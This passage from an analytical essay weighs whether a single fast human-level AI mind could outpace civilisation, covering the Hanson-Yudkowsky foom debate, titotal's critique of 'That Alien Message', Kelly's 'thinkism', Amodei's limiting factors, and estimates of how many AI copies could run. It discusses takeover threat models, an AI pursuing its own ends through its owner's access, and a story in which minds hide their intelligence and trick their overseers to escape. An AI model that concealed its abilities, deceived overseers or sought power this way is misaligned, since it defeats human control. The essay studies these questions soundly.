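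This is a serious barrier for a mind that acts alone, but a weaker one for a mind whose owner supports it. The owner already has a bank account, legal rights and perhaps a factory. Competing companies have strong reasons to give a useful system more access, and if one rich company does so, it matters little that most others refuse. If that company then races ahead, a human institution has won with the help of a very capable system, and it is odd to describe this as one mind outdoing civilisation. A mind that uses its owner's access for its own ends is more troubling. In one of Grace's scenarios, AI systems have no property or votes but speak very persuasively, and there is a constant risk that people will willingly hand them power.

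### People with AI tools

Grace also objects to comparing AI with unaided people. She writes that an AI agent that made art would be far faster than an artist of 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than an artist of late 2022 with image generators. She sees three advantages an agent might keep over people with tools. There may be no tool that can do the same job, an agent can take its final goal into account at every step, and using one's own mind is smoother than using a tool. She suspects this last advantage matters mostly for small, quick tasks. People who are good at mental arithmetic may buy cheaper groceries, but anyone making a large financial decision has time to find a calculator.

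How much this helps depends on how often the person has to step in. Suppose a tool works 1,000 times as fast as a person and does 99% of the thinking in a project, while the person does the remaining 1% at normal speed. The thinking then goes about 91 times as fast, and a mind as fast as the tool, working without the person, would do it 11 times faster still. That difference hardly matters in the earlier 100-month project, which had 90 months of thinking and ten of waiting, because the person with the tool would finish in about 11 months and the mind alone in just over ten. In an attack on a computer network, which involves very little waiting, the person would mostly slow the work down.

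The argument works only if people have tools about as fast as the mind they are competing with. It is therefore a good reason to doubt that one system among many would dominate, but it doesn't apply if only one fast mind exists.

### Thousands of small improvements

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had a similar argument on a shared blog in 2008, about whether a single AI could improve itself so quickly that it left everyone else behind. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the exchange and several later additions. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes Yudkowsky as saying that by "fast" he meant weeks or hours, not years. Hanson put the chance of one hand-coded AI suddenly going from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1%, and Yudkowsky put it at more than 10%. An AI that rewrites itself would not stay at the human level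 for long, but much of the debate also applies to an AI that stays there.

Hanson's example was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that people could use computers to build better tools, then use those to build even better ones. By 1968 Engelbart's team could demonstrate a mouse, video conferencing and linked documents to a thousand computer professionals. A few years later Engelbart lost most of the funding and the team dispersed. Hanson doubted that a glimpse of modern software would have helped the team much, because most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community that builds and uses them. He thought futurists underestimate how much every group depends on the rest of the economy, and called their visions of self-sufficient colonies and factories "dreams of autarky".

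A lone fast mind could think of ten thousand changes to a dentist's drill in a morning, but it would not know which ones dentists liked until some dentists had tried them.

Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools had improved too small a part of the work. If a tool accounts for 5% of a team's performance, making it 50% better improves the team by only 2.5%. If it accounts for half, the gain is 25%, which is more likely to lead to further improvements. Better editing software spares a writer some typing, but most of the effort goes into thinking of good sentences. Faster computers for analysing chip designs would likewise speed up progress less than designers who thought faster.

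He also admitted that a group which produces only 1% of the progress it uses gains 0.5% from a 50% boost to its own output. A mind running 1,000 times faster than a human would add about 0.05% to the hours of thought put in by the world's nine million researchers, so on this reckoning it would depend on other people for nearly everything. In a field with 500 full-time researchers, however, it would supply about 90% of the hours. Hanson's argument is therefore strongest against a mind that tries to replace a whole economy, and Yudkowsky's when a small field can achieve something important.

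Yudkowsky thought that Hanson's economic models failed to distinguish speed from numbers. Nine women, he pointed out, can't have a baby in one month. He argued that computers a hundred times as fast could run the same researchers a hundred times faster, a hundred times as many researchers, or some mixture, so the best choice must be at least as good as giving the original researchers a hundred times as long. This is true of their thinking, though not of their experiments. The argument shows that speed is valuable, but it doesn't show that one fast mind would be enough, because it speeds up an entire research community. Hanson defended the usual practice of combining the number, hours, speed and training of workers into one quantity of labour, but agreed that a model could reasonably treat speed differently.

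Yudkowsky also defended the single mind by noting that human economies lose output to poor incentives, badly run organisations, regulation and taxes. He saw no reason why one mind should suffer these losses. Hanson answered that the more basic reason for diminishing returns is that people take the easiest gains first. A lone mind would face this problem too, and a fast one would reach it sooner.

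### Adding minds together

Grace tests the argument that AI will take over by replacing "AI system" with "corporation". Corporations pursue goals that differ from ours and do things far beyond any individual's abilities, yet few people expect one to destroy humanity. Nate Soares, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute at the time, answered on Twitter that people cannot be combined into a superintelligent company. Jenner and Treutlein (2022) add in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments* that a corporation contains relatively few people, who find it hard to coordinate because their interests only partly agree.

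Soares points out in a brief reply that ten thousand average physicists will not necessarily have the idea that one Einstein would have had, so eight billion people are not simply equivalent to a mind eight billion times as powerful as one person's. This weakens the case for humanity, and the argument applies even if there is only one AI. However, Soares was discussing superintelligence, and giving a human-level mind extra years may be no better a substitute for Einstein than adding more people. People in companies also combine their abilities well enough to build airliners.

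Jenner and Treutlein's broader answer to Grace is that people will keep building more capable systems until some can overpower humanity. That may be right, but it is no longer an argument about a human-level mind.

People who expect AI to coordinate better than humans are usually thinking of many copies of one system. Copies could start with the same training, exchange information much faster than people can talk, and perhaps learn directly from each other's experience. They might also read each other's code, although they would have to check that the code they saw was the code actually running. Grace herself guesses that AI systems would coordinate better than people. A thousand copies are still a population, even if they share a name and an owner. Holden Karnofsky argues that a large number of copies could defeat humanity, but their success would not show that one fast mind could do the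 same.

The copies might also find it harder to share their thoughts than this suggests. Yudkowsky imagined two AIs with identical code that each see an apple for the first time. Each forms its own concept of the apple and builds further ideas on it, so their thoughts are soon effectively in different languages. Today's AI agents mostly avoid the problem by writing to each other in ordinary words, which is slower and loses detail, as it does for people. Yudkowsky saw this difficulty as a reason to expect one AI to keep its improvements to itself. But while it strengthens the case for a single AI that pulls ahead, it weakens the case for copies that work together perfectly. Anyone who uses both arguments has to explain how an AI could share its thoughts easily with its copies but not with its competitors.

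### Keeping a lead

*Surprised by Brains* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes two observers arguing about early humans before civilisation. The sceptic expects chimpanzees to share in whatever humans achieve, because such close relatives should be nearly as good as humans at trading ideas. The believer thinks chimpanzees can offer too little in return to justify the effort of explaining ideas to them. Hanson objected in the comments that ideas do spread between people, through imitation and conversation, and asked what would stop them from spreading in future. Yudkowsky answered that a human could not use an AI's improved thinking methods or faster neurons.

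He was right about brains, and speed is about the clearest example of an advantage that people cannot copy. But they can copy what a fast mind makes. A rival company can take apart a new battery and build one like it without thinking any faster. Rivals can also build fast minds of their own, since, as Hanson pointed out in 2011, every AI team has access to silicon's advantages over brains.

Yudkowsky thought that trade between people and very fast AIs would end, because no such AI would spend a year of its own time explaining something to a human in exchange for a slow and probably wrong answer. At a speed-up factor of 1,000, an hour's conversation takes six weeks of the mind's time, although it could think about other things between sentences. This delay is a good reason for the mind not to ask people for advice, but a much weaker reason not to trade with them, since people also own the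 mines, power stations and chip factories that a mind without hands needs.

A fast mind could still do a great deal before its rivals caught up. Yudkowsky gives the example of digital copies of human brains that run 10,000 times faster than people. A group of them that gets an improvement 50 minutes before anyone else gains nearly a year of its own time. A mind running 1,000 times faster than people, with a six-month lead, would have 500 years. However, Yudkowsky's example assumed nanotechnology that could rebuild the group's hardware at once. In today's computer industry, as he acknowledged, a promising laboratory result is of little use until somebody builds a new factory. In six months the mind could design an enormous number of chips, but its owners could manufacture and test only one or two rounds of them. The value of nearly all of the 500 years would depend on how much the mind could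 find out without making anything.

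## Arguments about replacing experiment with thought

A mind that cannot make anything can still study observations that other people have recorded. Yudkowsky thinks these observations contain far more information than scientists have ever extracted from them. He argued this in a short story, *That Alien Message* (2008), which people still cite in debates about how much a fast mind could do without a laboratory.

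### That Alien Message

The story takes place on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 on our scale and one person in a thousand has Einstein's potential, instead of one in a million. One night the stars begin to change brightness, one star at a time, about once a second. Each becomes either 256 times brighter or 256 times dimmer, so each change carries one bit of information. The changes are synchronised only when seen from Earth, which suggests somebody is sending a message.

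After about five hours the sequence starts to repeat itself, with small differences. The bits come in groups of 32, with 512 groups to a row. The flickering stops after 256 rows, or 4,194,304 bits. The whole sequence takes seven weeks and comes to half a megabyte, about as much as a small photograph.

Physicists and code-breakers spend years on this one frame and end up with two theories. The frame may show objects in a five-dimensional space, or it may describe a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to fixed rules. To avoid fooling themselves, they sometimes show gifted students only the first 32 rows and check how well the students' theories predict the other 224.

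Ten years later a second frame begins. Its first 128 bits, which take about two minutes to arrive, are consistent with objects having moved slightly in five dimensions, and look nothing like the next state of any leading automaton. The third frame, ten years after that, contains information about acceleration and forces a major revision. The fourth adds little, and the fifth looks almost exactly as the physicists expect. They have worked out much of the physics of another universe from about two megabytes of data.

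Millennia later, people realise they are watching a film made by slow and rather dim aliens, who run our universe as a simulation and are trying to teach us the word "rock". The humans hide how clever they are and eventually get out. Between the first lesson and the escape, three days pass for the aliens and half a billion years for the humans.

The humans therefore think about 61 billion times faster than the aliens, and their ten years between frames last five thousandths of a second for the aliens. A mind with a speed-up factor of 1,000, watching ordinary video at 30 frames a second, gets 33 seconds between frames. It could get ten years by pausing the film for three and a half days, but it would spend them alone, whereas almost all the brainpower on Yudkowsky's Earth goes into the message. A million scientists working on a frame for ten years would do ten million working years of thinking,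 which would take the fast mind about 2,300 calendar years. The 2024 animation of *That Alien Message*, adapted by Arthur Frost, fits a million human years into about three alien hours, which is still a ratio of about three billion.

One viewer of the animation objected that the humans have a whole universe in which to compute and run experiments, while an AI has only the computers that people give it. The humans also start with thousands of years of their own science. Even so, they need more than thought to escape. They read the aliens' scientific papers and trick someone outside into doing physical work for them. Earlier in the story, a civilisation full of Einsteins thinks for ten years without working out which of its two theories is right, and then two minutes of new data settle the question.

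### What one bit can do

Yudkowsky accepts that there is a limit to what anyone can learn from a given amount of data. On average, one more bit cannot rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by how likely they are. To see why, suppose that every hypothesis predicts the next bit exactly, and that the hypotheses predicting a 1 have a combined probability of p. A 1 arrives with probability p and eliminates the other 1 − p. A 0 arrives with probability 1 − p and eliminates p. The expected share eliminated is

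p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

which reaches its maximum of one half when p is one half. It takes about 30 ideal bits to find the truth among a billion equally likely hypotheses. A less efficient reasoner, who eliminates only a quarter of them with each bit, needs about 72.

By this count, the story is possible, because a frame has over four million bits and a computer program that states Newton's laws needs only a few thousand. Yudkowsky concludes that scientists, Einstein included, come nowhere near the limit of what can be inferred from data. His best-known example is a superintelligence that reasons perfectly about probabilities and watches a falling apple through a webcam. By the third frame, he wrote, it would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory that gravity is a curvature of space and time, though it might still prefer Newton's theory. He added that it might guess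 general relativity from a single frame that showed how a blade of grass bends.

He added that a bit provides information about a quantity only if the two are correlated across the worlds the observer thinks possible. This condition matters a great deal for the apple.

### Two apples and a breeze

In 2023 a computational physicist who writes as titotal replied to the apple example, granting that the first few frames would teach an ideal reasoner a lot. Two frames of a slightly rotating apple could be enough to infer solid objects in three dimensions, and a third could reveal that the apple accelerates. After that the gains shrink quickly, because each frame closely resembles the ones before. If the reasoner can already predict a bit with 99% confidence, the formula above gives an expected elimination of about 2% instead of 50%. More pixels don't help either if they record nothing new, as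 when the lens cap is on.

The film also lacks the evidence that would point to Newton. His theory holds that all masses attract each other, but two apples that fall side by side do not visibly approach each other. titotal works out the attraction between two apples of 0.1 kg each, half a metre apart:

F = Gm²/r² = (6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ × 0.1²) / 0.5² ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons

a = F/m ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ metres per second squared

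titotal's own figure for the acceleration is 2 × 10⁻¹², less than a tenth of this, apparently because of a missed division by the apple's mass. With the right value, each apple would move 1.3 nanometres in ten seconds, about the width of a dozen hydrogen atoms instead of one. In empty space the two would meet after about 30 hours, not five days.

The webcam still could not detect this attraction. An apple takes less than half a second to fall a metre, and in that time it moves about three trillionths of a metre towards its neighbour. If each pixel covers a millimetre, the movement is nearly 400 million times too small to see. titotal estimates that a gentle breeze pushes on an apple with a force of 0.02 newtons, more than seven billion times the attraction. Averaging over more film would not remove the wind's effect, because two apples close together change the flow of air between them, and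 this alone may make them drift together.

Measuring the attraction between the apples requires removing everything else that moves them. Henry Cavendish did this in the 1790s with lead balls of about 160 kilograms, a delicate torsion balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts. Such an experiment has to be deliberate, as titotal remarks.

Many other theories also fit the film. The camera might be in an accelerating spaceship, the ground might pull on everything with a constant force, or objects might speed up unless something stops them. Newton's explanation needs an unseen body about 10²⁵ times as heavy as anything in view. Even a reasoner who guessed that the body existed would struggle to find the right law, because over a one-metre fall gravity strengthens by about three parts in ten million if it follows the inverse square of distance, and about five if it follows the inverse cube.

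General relativity is harder still. titotal mentions the orbit of Mercury, whose closest point to the Sun shifts more each century than Newton's theory predicts. titotal gives the excess as 38 arcseconds, the value Urbain Le Verrier published in 1859. The modern value is about 43 arcseconds, or roughly a hundredth of a degree.

Mercury's orbit is a good example for both sides. Le Verrier found in old astronomical records that it differed from what Newton's theory predicted, and in 1915 Einstein explained the discrepancy without any new measurements. But Le Verrier had attributed it to an unseen planet. The same reasoning about irregularities in the orbit of Uranus had led him to predict Neptune, which astronomers found almost exactly where he told them to look. They searched for decades for the second planet, which they called Vulcan, but it did not exist. A cleverer Le Verrier might also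 have thought of curved space, but he would still have needed telescopes to rule out Vulcan.

titotal illustrated the essay with a picture of an apple and one of grass, and asked readers how a superintelligence might deduce relativity from them. Both were computer graphics. The software behind them contained neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's.

### Ideal induction and the camera

Defenders of Yudkowsky can answer that his claim was about something close to an ideal reasoner, not the clever physicist with a webcam that titotal described. That ideal is Solomonoff induction, which the mathematician Ray Solomonoff devised in the 1960s. Its hypotheses are all the computer programs that could generate the data. A program L bits long gets a starting weight of 2^−L and is eliminated as soon as its output disagrees with an observation. Short programs start with much more weight than long ones,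 so if a short program can express the true laws of physics, a modest amount of data might be enough to make it the leading hypothesis.

The laws of physics may well be short. Einstein's equations fit on one line for anyone who already knows the mathematics of curved spaces. An inverse-square force is a natural guess in three dimensions, because an influence that spreads out evenly covers a sphere whose area grows with the square of the distance. A real film also shows more than motion. One reader of *That Alien Message* spent five minutes listing what a video of a falling rock might reveal, including the density of the air, the structure of the camera and the colours the camera's makers can see. Another replied that the list assumed prior knowledge of planets, minerals and optics.

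A program needs more than the laws of physics to reproduce the pixels. It must also specify a planet, an apple, a light source, a lens and a sensor, along with a rule that turns events in this world into numbers in an image file. Suppose three frames show a red patch that drops by one row and then by three more. A program that simulates gravity and a camera can generate those frames, but so can a program that moves a red patch down by one row and then by three. If the second program is only 100 bits shorter, about a dozen characters of text, its starting weight is 2^100 times as great, or roughly 10^30.

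The longer program makes up for its extra length only if the film shows enough different events, such as bounces, shadows and swaying branches, for a few general laws to describe them more briefly than a separate rule for each. Three frames of one apple show far too few.

The reasoner must also decide how much of what it sees to attribute to the camera. If an apple looks bigger in each frame, it might be approaching or swelling, or the lens might be zooming in. Simple physics with a complicated camera can fit the same pictures as complicated physics with a simple camera, and the two explanations may lead to different predictions about what happens next.

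Solomonoff induction gives some weight to every program before it sees any data, so in that sense it considers every computable theory from the start. The fact that general relativity is "under consideration" therefore doesn't show that it has been deduced. titotal makes a similar point about a monkey at a typewriter, which could type the equations of gravity without having deduced them.

No computer can run Solomonoff's full method, however fast it is. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, presents the method as an attempt to build a universal predictor that a computer could run, and shows that the attempt fails, using a generalised version of an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. In its basic form, the argument takes any computable predictor and builds a sequence that always does the opposite of what is predicted. A computer can generate this sequence by running the predictor,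 so the sequence follows a definite rule, yet the predictor gets every step wrong. Sterkenburg also critically examines the idea that Solomonoff's method is a proper ideal for machine learning.

Approximations can run, but extra speed helps them little. Each added bit of length doubles the number of possible programs, so a 1,000-fold speed-up lets a search through all of them reach programs only about ten bits longer.

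People don't discover things by such a search, and neither would a human-equivalent mind. It would rely on what it had already learned, which for an AI would include a large library of physics. titotal admits that no real AI would have to start with two frames. In practice, the mind would not need to rediscover relativity, and the harder problem would be finding out things that are not in the library.

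### Thinkism

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, doubts that thought could do much to solve that problem. In *Thinkism* (2008), he used the word "thinkism" for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. He was arguing against the idea that a smarter-than-human AI would transform the world within days of its arrival.

Kelly's main examples are cancer and ageing. He argues that nobody could discover how the human body works just by reading and thinking about the existing literature, because it does not contain enough of the right data. Getting that data requires experiments on living things, which take days, months or years. He also argues that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. In *The Thinkism Fallacy*, a restatement of the argument, Kelly adds that science also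 rewards imagination and persistence, and that the best ideas often come from people who are not the cleverest.

He is right that thought cannot make a cell divide sooner, and this alone rules out a cure for ageing by the end of the week. But he asserts that the existing literature is insufficient without showing it, and his claim about colliders is too strong, since old measurements can yield new knowledge, as measurements of Mercury's orbit did. His advice to "relax" doesn't follow either, because he expects AI to accelerate discovery significantly, and that could matter a great deal even if nothing happens on the first day.

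*Think Twice* (2013), a detailed reply to Kelly, collects cases in which people had everything they needed for an invention but did not make it. The ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had the materials for a hot-air balloon, but the first historic flight was in 1783. Craftsmen were making lenses at least 2,700 years ago, long before anybody built a microscope. The Antikythera mechanism, a Greek astronomical calculator with about 30 bronze gears, dates from around 100 BC, and nothing of similar complexity appeared for 1,400 years.

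These delays suggest that records and workshops already contain what is needed for discoveries that nobody has had the time or ingenuity to make. However, such discoveries are easy to pick out in hindsight. Somebody in ancient Alexandria with a thousand years to think would have come up with the balloon, but also with many machines that don't fly, and would have had to build some of them to find out which ones worked.

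*Think Twice* also describes a study in which half of the participants recognised Napoleon in a portrait of six by seven pixels, which takes only 168 bits to specify. The participants already knew his face, and picking one face out of 10,000 familiar ones requires only about 13 bits. Nobody could have drawn an unknown man's face in any detail from those 42 pixels.

### Amodei's limiting factors

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, takes a position between Kelly's and Yudkowsky's. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he imagines millions of copies of an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and working at 10 to 100 times human speed. He thinks they would neither transform the world in days nor be so short of data that they added very little. He suggests asking how much extra intelligence helps with a particular task. An air force that has run out of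 planes gains little from more pilots, and a laboratory could similarly have more intelligence than it can use.

Amodei lists five factors that might hold intelligence back, including the speed of the outside world and a lack of data. Cells, animals, machinery and other people all work at limited speeds, which matters most when experiments have to follow one another. On data, he agrees with Kelly that particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them. Laws, habits and governments also impose limits, for example through the rules for drug trials. Physics does too, since nothing travels faster than light and computation uses energy.

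The remaining factor is intrinsic complexity. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If the error in a forecast doubles every day, measurements 1,000 times as precise extend the forecast by about ten days, while thinking 1,000 times as long about the original measurements hardly extends it.

Intelligence can loosen some of these limits over time. Researchers might invent a test on cells in a dish that replaces a test on live animals, or design the bigger accelerator that the physicists need. Amodei expects the other factors to constrain AI severely at first and less so later, although the laws of physics will not change.

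For biology, he guesses that his millions of copies would make discoveries at least ten times as fast as people do, fitting 50 to 100 years of progress into five to ten. He doubts that they could fit 100 years into one, because too many experiments and pieces of equipment would have to work the first time. He finds it easier to imagine 1,000 years of progress in five to ten, because the delay for each round of experiments is roughly constant but many projects can run at once.

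The guess depends on his view that biology lacks talent more than data. He points out that a few scientists make many of the major discoveries, often several each, and that some discoveries could have come much earlier. His example is CRISPR, a gene-editing method that comes from the immune system of bacteria. He writes that biologists had known of the natural version since the 1980s and took another 25 years to see its use. This overstates the case, because biologists noticed the strange repeated sequences in 1987 but did not connect them with immunity until 2005, after sequencing the genomes of many bacteria and viruses. An experiment confirmed the connection only in 2007, and gene editing followed about five years later. A faster thinker could have shortened those five years, but the evidence did not exist for much of the earlier period.

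A commenter on *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a LessWrong discussion of Amodei's essay, complained that the essay imagines AIs that are 100 times faster rather than radically smarter. That makes the essay more relevant to a fast human-level mind. But a million copies at ten times human speed do 10,000 times as much thinking as one mind at 1,000 times human speed. If the copies would speed up biology only about tenfold, we should not expect the single mind to do better.

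The fast mind might not do much worse, though, because it need not sit idle while cells grow. With 4,400 working years of thought in each calendar year, it could direct a thousand laboratories at once and give each more attention than four full-time scientists could, but it would first have to persuade them to take its instructions. In a short response to Amodei, Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024) puts more weight than he does on human failings and on legal and institutional constraints, which would matter most here.

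### Records, simulations and measurements

Much of the disagreement arises because people use "thinking" to mean different activities. One is drawing inferences from existing records, which a fast mind can do entirely at its own speed. Researchers have begun to test how far such inference can go by using language models trained only on old texts.

But a lone mind would have trouble checking its conclusions. The physicists in Yudkowsky's story could always find students who had not seen the data, whereas a lone mind could test a theory on part of the record only if it had left that part unread. The record also omits the unwritten know-how that Grace mentions. According to an opinion article in the Taipei Times (2026), anyone who tried to capture that know-how with cameras and microphones everywhere would run into European privacy law.

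One reader of Kelly's essay argued that when scientists can move enough of reality into a digital model, experimenting on the model is itself a kind of thinking. Such simulation works well where people already know the rules and the numbers, as engineers do for a steel bridge. The results follow from what the makers put in, so they can be surprising, but they cannot show that a drug damages the liver through a protein that nobody included. Kelly adds that somebody has to check a model of a living cell against real cells, which grow no faster than before. A simulation can also look right when its physics is wrong, as titotal's computer-generated apple did.

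Simulations also take computer time, and a fast mind has to wait for them as it waits for any other machine. Its owners could buy a faster computer, but that computer would run simulations just as quickly for human scientists.

When rival theories agree on all the existing data, only a new measurement can separate them, but thought can reduce the number of measurements needed. *Think Twice* suggests that a higher intelligence might learn from ten experiments what a lesser one would learn from a thousand. The earlier example of one faulty part among 1,024 shows that such a saving is possible but limited. Finding the part takes about 512 tests on average if the parts are tested one at a time, and ten if they are tested in well-chosen groups. Further thought can't guarantee finding it in nine, because nine yes-or-no answers can distinguish only 512 cases. Learning more from each test would then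 require an instrument that records more than a yes or a no.

Suppose a human team needs 40 rounds of experiments on cells, and each round takes three weeks of growth and three weeks of analysis and planning. The project lasts 240 weeks. A fast mind that thinks between rounds in almost no time, but runs the same 40 rounds, finishes in 120 weeks. If it uses the equivalent of several decades of planning to reduce the number of rounds to ten, it finishes in 30 weeks, eight times as fast as the team. But if the team copied that plan, it would need only 60 weeks.

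## Models of many fast copies

A mind that runs as software can be copied. Raising and training another human engineer takes twenty years or more, while copying an AI takes only as long as moving its files to another machine. The copy starts with everything the original learned in training. The main limit on the number of copies is then the supply of computer chips.

### Karnofsky's calculation

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, estimated how many copies the first human-level AI might have in *AI could defeat all of us combined*, a 2022 essay on his blog Cold Takes. The estimate relies on the fact that training a model takes far more computation than running it. Karnofsky assumed that training would take 10^30 FLOP (single arithmetic operations), and that running one copy at human speed would take 10^14 FLOP per second. Then

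10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds ≈ 317 million years

Whoever trained the system could use as much computation as training took to run about 300 million copies for a year each. That is more than 100 times as many as there are people in the US armed forces, reserves included, and about 6% of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky expected the copies to earn money for more hardware and find ways to use it more efficiently, so that there might be billions of them.

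Both inputs are guesses based on a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which compares AI systems with the brain. The training compute is about ten times what Cotra expected a developer to have available in 2036, and the compute needed to run a copy is a tenth of her central estimate. The number of copies depends on the ratio between the two. If 10^28 FLOP of training were enough, as some later forecasts assume, the same calculation would give only about 3 million copies. By this method, training with less compute gives a smaller first population, although a company can also run copies on chips it never used for training.

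Karnofsky argues that copies without bodies could still act in the world through people and computer networks. He also thinks that a single AI with access to enough hardware could become many. The earlier example, a mind that thinks 1,000 times faster than a person and earns $264 million a year, shows how quickly this might happen. Nvidia's H100, the chip that analysts use as a unit of AI computing power, performs about 10^15 FLOP per second and rents for around $2 an hour. On Karnofsky's assumptions, the mind would need 100 of these chips, which would cost $1.75 million a year, so its first year's earnings could pay to run about 150 minds like itself for a year. This estimate leaves out the extra cost of speed, and customers might not have enough work for all the copies. Still, a fast mind that earns more than it costs to run is unlikely to remain the only one for long unless its owners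 want it to.

### How many copies could today's chips run?

In *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025), Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, estimated that OpenAI could run about 7 million "digital workers" on hardware that already existed, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The estimate covers only the tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5 model could do at the time.

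Epoch AI first estimated that GPT-5 produced about 19 trillion tokens a day. A token is a piece of text, on average about three-quarters of an English word. People think at roughly 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, so GPT-5's output would match that of 80 million workers. But a token from GPT-5 may be worth less than a token of human thought. On software tasks that take a person an hour, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens. At that rate, a day's work takes 0.8 to 8 million tokens, and GPT-5's output would match that of 2.4 to 24 million workers. The figure of 7 million combines the two methods.

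Comparing the computing power of chips and brains gives a very different answer. If a brain performs 10^15 FLOP per second, the chips that OpenAI used to run its models could support only about 100,000 workers. With Karnofsky's figure of 10^14, they could support about a million.

The hardware has grown since then. Epoch AI had assumed that OpenAI owned or rented the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s, but its later *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates 1.7 million for 2025. All else being equal, that would raise the number of workers from 7 million to about 11 million. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), a blog post, estimates 6.8 million for the entire world. This is lower than Epoch AI's updated figure for OpenAI alone, mainly because the post's standard worker writes 100 tokens a second, about 12 times the speed of human thought in Epoch AI's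 first method.

Milkweed, in *Compute as People*, estimated that half an hour on an H100 could replace an hour of expert labour on tasks that models could already do. At that rate, the roughly 4 million H100-equivalents that Nvidia had supplied by the end of 2024 could do the work of 8 million people at any moment, less than 1% of the world's knowledge workers. Because chips can run around the clock, that equals the work of about 35 million full-time employees.

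These numbers are smaller than some forecasters had expected. *Counting AGIs* quotes an earlier prediction of 30 million copies of GPT-6, by the researcher Tom Davidson, and one of perhaps 100 million human-equivalents soon after AI reaches the human level, by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. But even a few million copies would be comparable in number to the world's nine million human researchers. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) says it is plausible that there will be hundreds of thousands or even millions of artificial researchers, if not at first then within a few years, and that it is hard to believe so many would have a negligible effect on research.

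### More copies or faster copies

The owner of a fixed number of chips can run many slow copies or fewer fast ones. To produce each token, a chip has to read all of the model's parameters, the numbers that training has set, from its memory. It can then use them for a whole batch of requests at once. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, works out what this means for speed and cost. For a model on a single chip, the time per token is the larger of

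pN/B and 2Nb/C

where N is the number of parameters, p the bytes each one takes up, B the bytes the chip can read per second, b the number of requests in the batch and C the operations it can perform per second. The cost of a token, in chip-seconds, is this time divided by b.

An H100 can read a model with 8 billion two-byte parameters about 210 times a second. It can therefore generate about 210 tokens a second for one user, or for each of about 300 users at once. Serving fewer than 300 users raises the cost of each token without speeding up anyone's output.

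To run the model faster, the owner has to divide it among several chips, so that each has less to read. But the chips then have to combine their results about four times in every layer, and this takes longer the more chips there are. Eventually, adding another chip slows the model down. In Erdil's simple version of the calculation, Llama 3 70B, a model with 70 billion parameters, reaches its top speed of 234 tokens a second on 26 H100s. GPT-4, if an unofficial description of its design is right, reaches 56 tokens a second on 173 H100s. Top speed falls roughly with the square root of a model's size, so a model four times as large runs about half as fast.

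In the simple version, running a model at top speed costs only about three times as much per token as at the cheapest setting. Erdil notes that the real range is much wider, because chips can exchange only so much data per second and the owner has to shrink the batches to reduce the data exchanged. Prices reflect this. In February 2026, Anthropic introduced a fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 that wrote up to 2.5 times as fast for six times the price.

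AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, background research for a 2025 scenario about the near future of AI, works through the choice for a hypothetical model with 10 trillion parameters on 1,000 hypothetical chips:

| | Many copies | Fast copies |
|---|---|---|
| Number of copies | 440,000 | 1,000 |
| Tokens per second, each | 45 | 1,350 |
| Tokens per second, all copies | 19.8 million | 1.35 million |

Making the copies 30 times faster leaves 440 times fewer of them, and the total output falls by a factor of nearly 15. The fast copies are still better if 30 is greater than 440^λ, where λ is the parallel exponent, which means λ must be below about 0.56. Anthropic's prices lead to a similar threshold. On a fixed budget, its fast mode replaces six copies with one that is 2.5 times as fast, which is better if λ is below about 0.51. Forecasters' guesses for AI research run from about 0.4 to 0.6, so nobody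 can say with confidence which choice is better. *Compute Forecast* assumes a compromise in early 2027, with 300,000 copies at around 20 times human thinking speed.

Tokens per second also exaggerate how fast a model works. A rate of 100 tokens a second is 12 times the speed of human thought by Epoch AI's conversion. But if an hour of human work takes the model between 100,000 and a million tokens, it needs between 17 minutes and nearly three hours at that rate, so it works at 0.4 to 4 times human speed. At 1,000 tokens a second, which is possible on the newest chips, it works at 4 to 36 times human speed. Reaching 1,000 times human speed would require at least 28,000 tokens a second, or a model that needs far fewer tokens per task. Large numbers of moderately fast copies are therefore closer than a mind that runs 1,000 times faster than a person, which is still some way off.

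### Slow corporations

More thinking speeds up AI research only if researchers can also test their ideas, and those tests run on the same scarce chips. Ryan Greenblatt and Eli Lifland proposed a way to estimate the combined effect in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025). They imagine three companies that use the same total amount of computing, 10 million H100-years:

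| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | Median of a leading AI company | Mixed, with a few of the best | All among the world's best |
| H100s | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

NormalCorp resembles a future AI company. AutomatedCorp is the same company after AI copies that think 50 times faster than people have replaced its staff. The copies experience a calendar year as 50 years, so the company's 10 million chips seem to them to run at a fiftieth of the speed, which is like having only 200,000 chips. SlowCorp is the opposite case, a company whose people have a fiftieth of the usual time to think.

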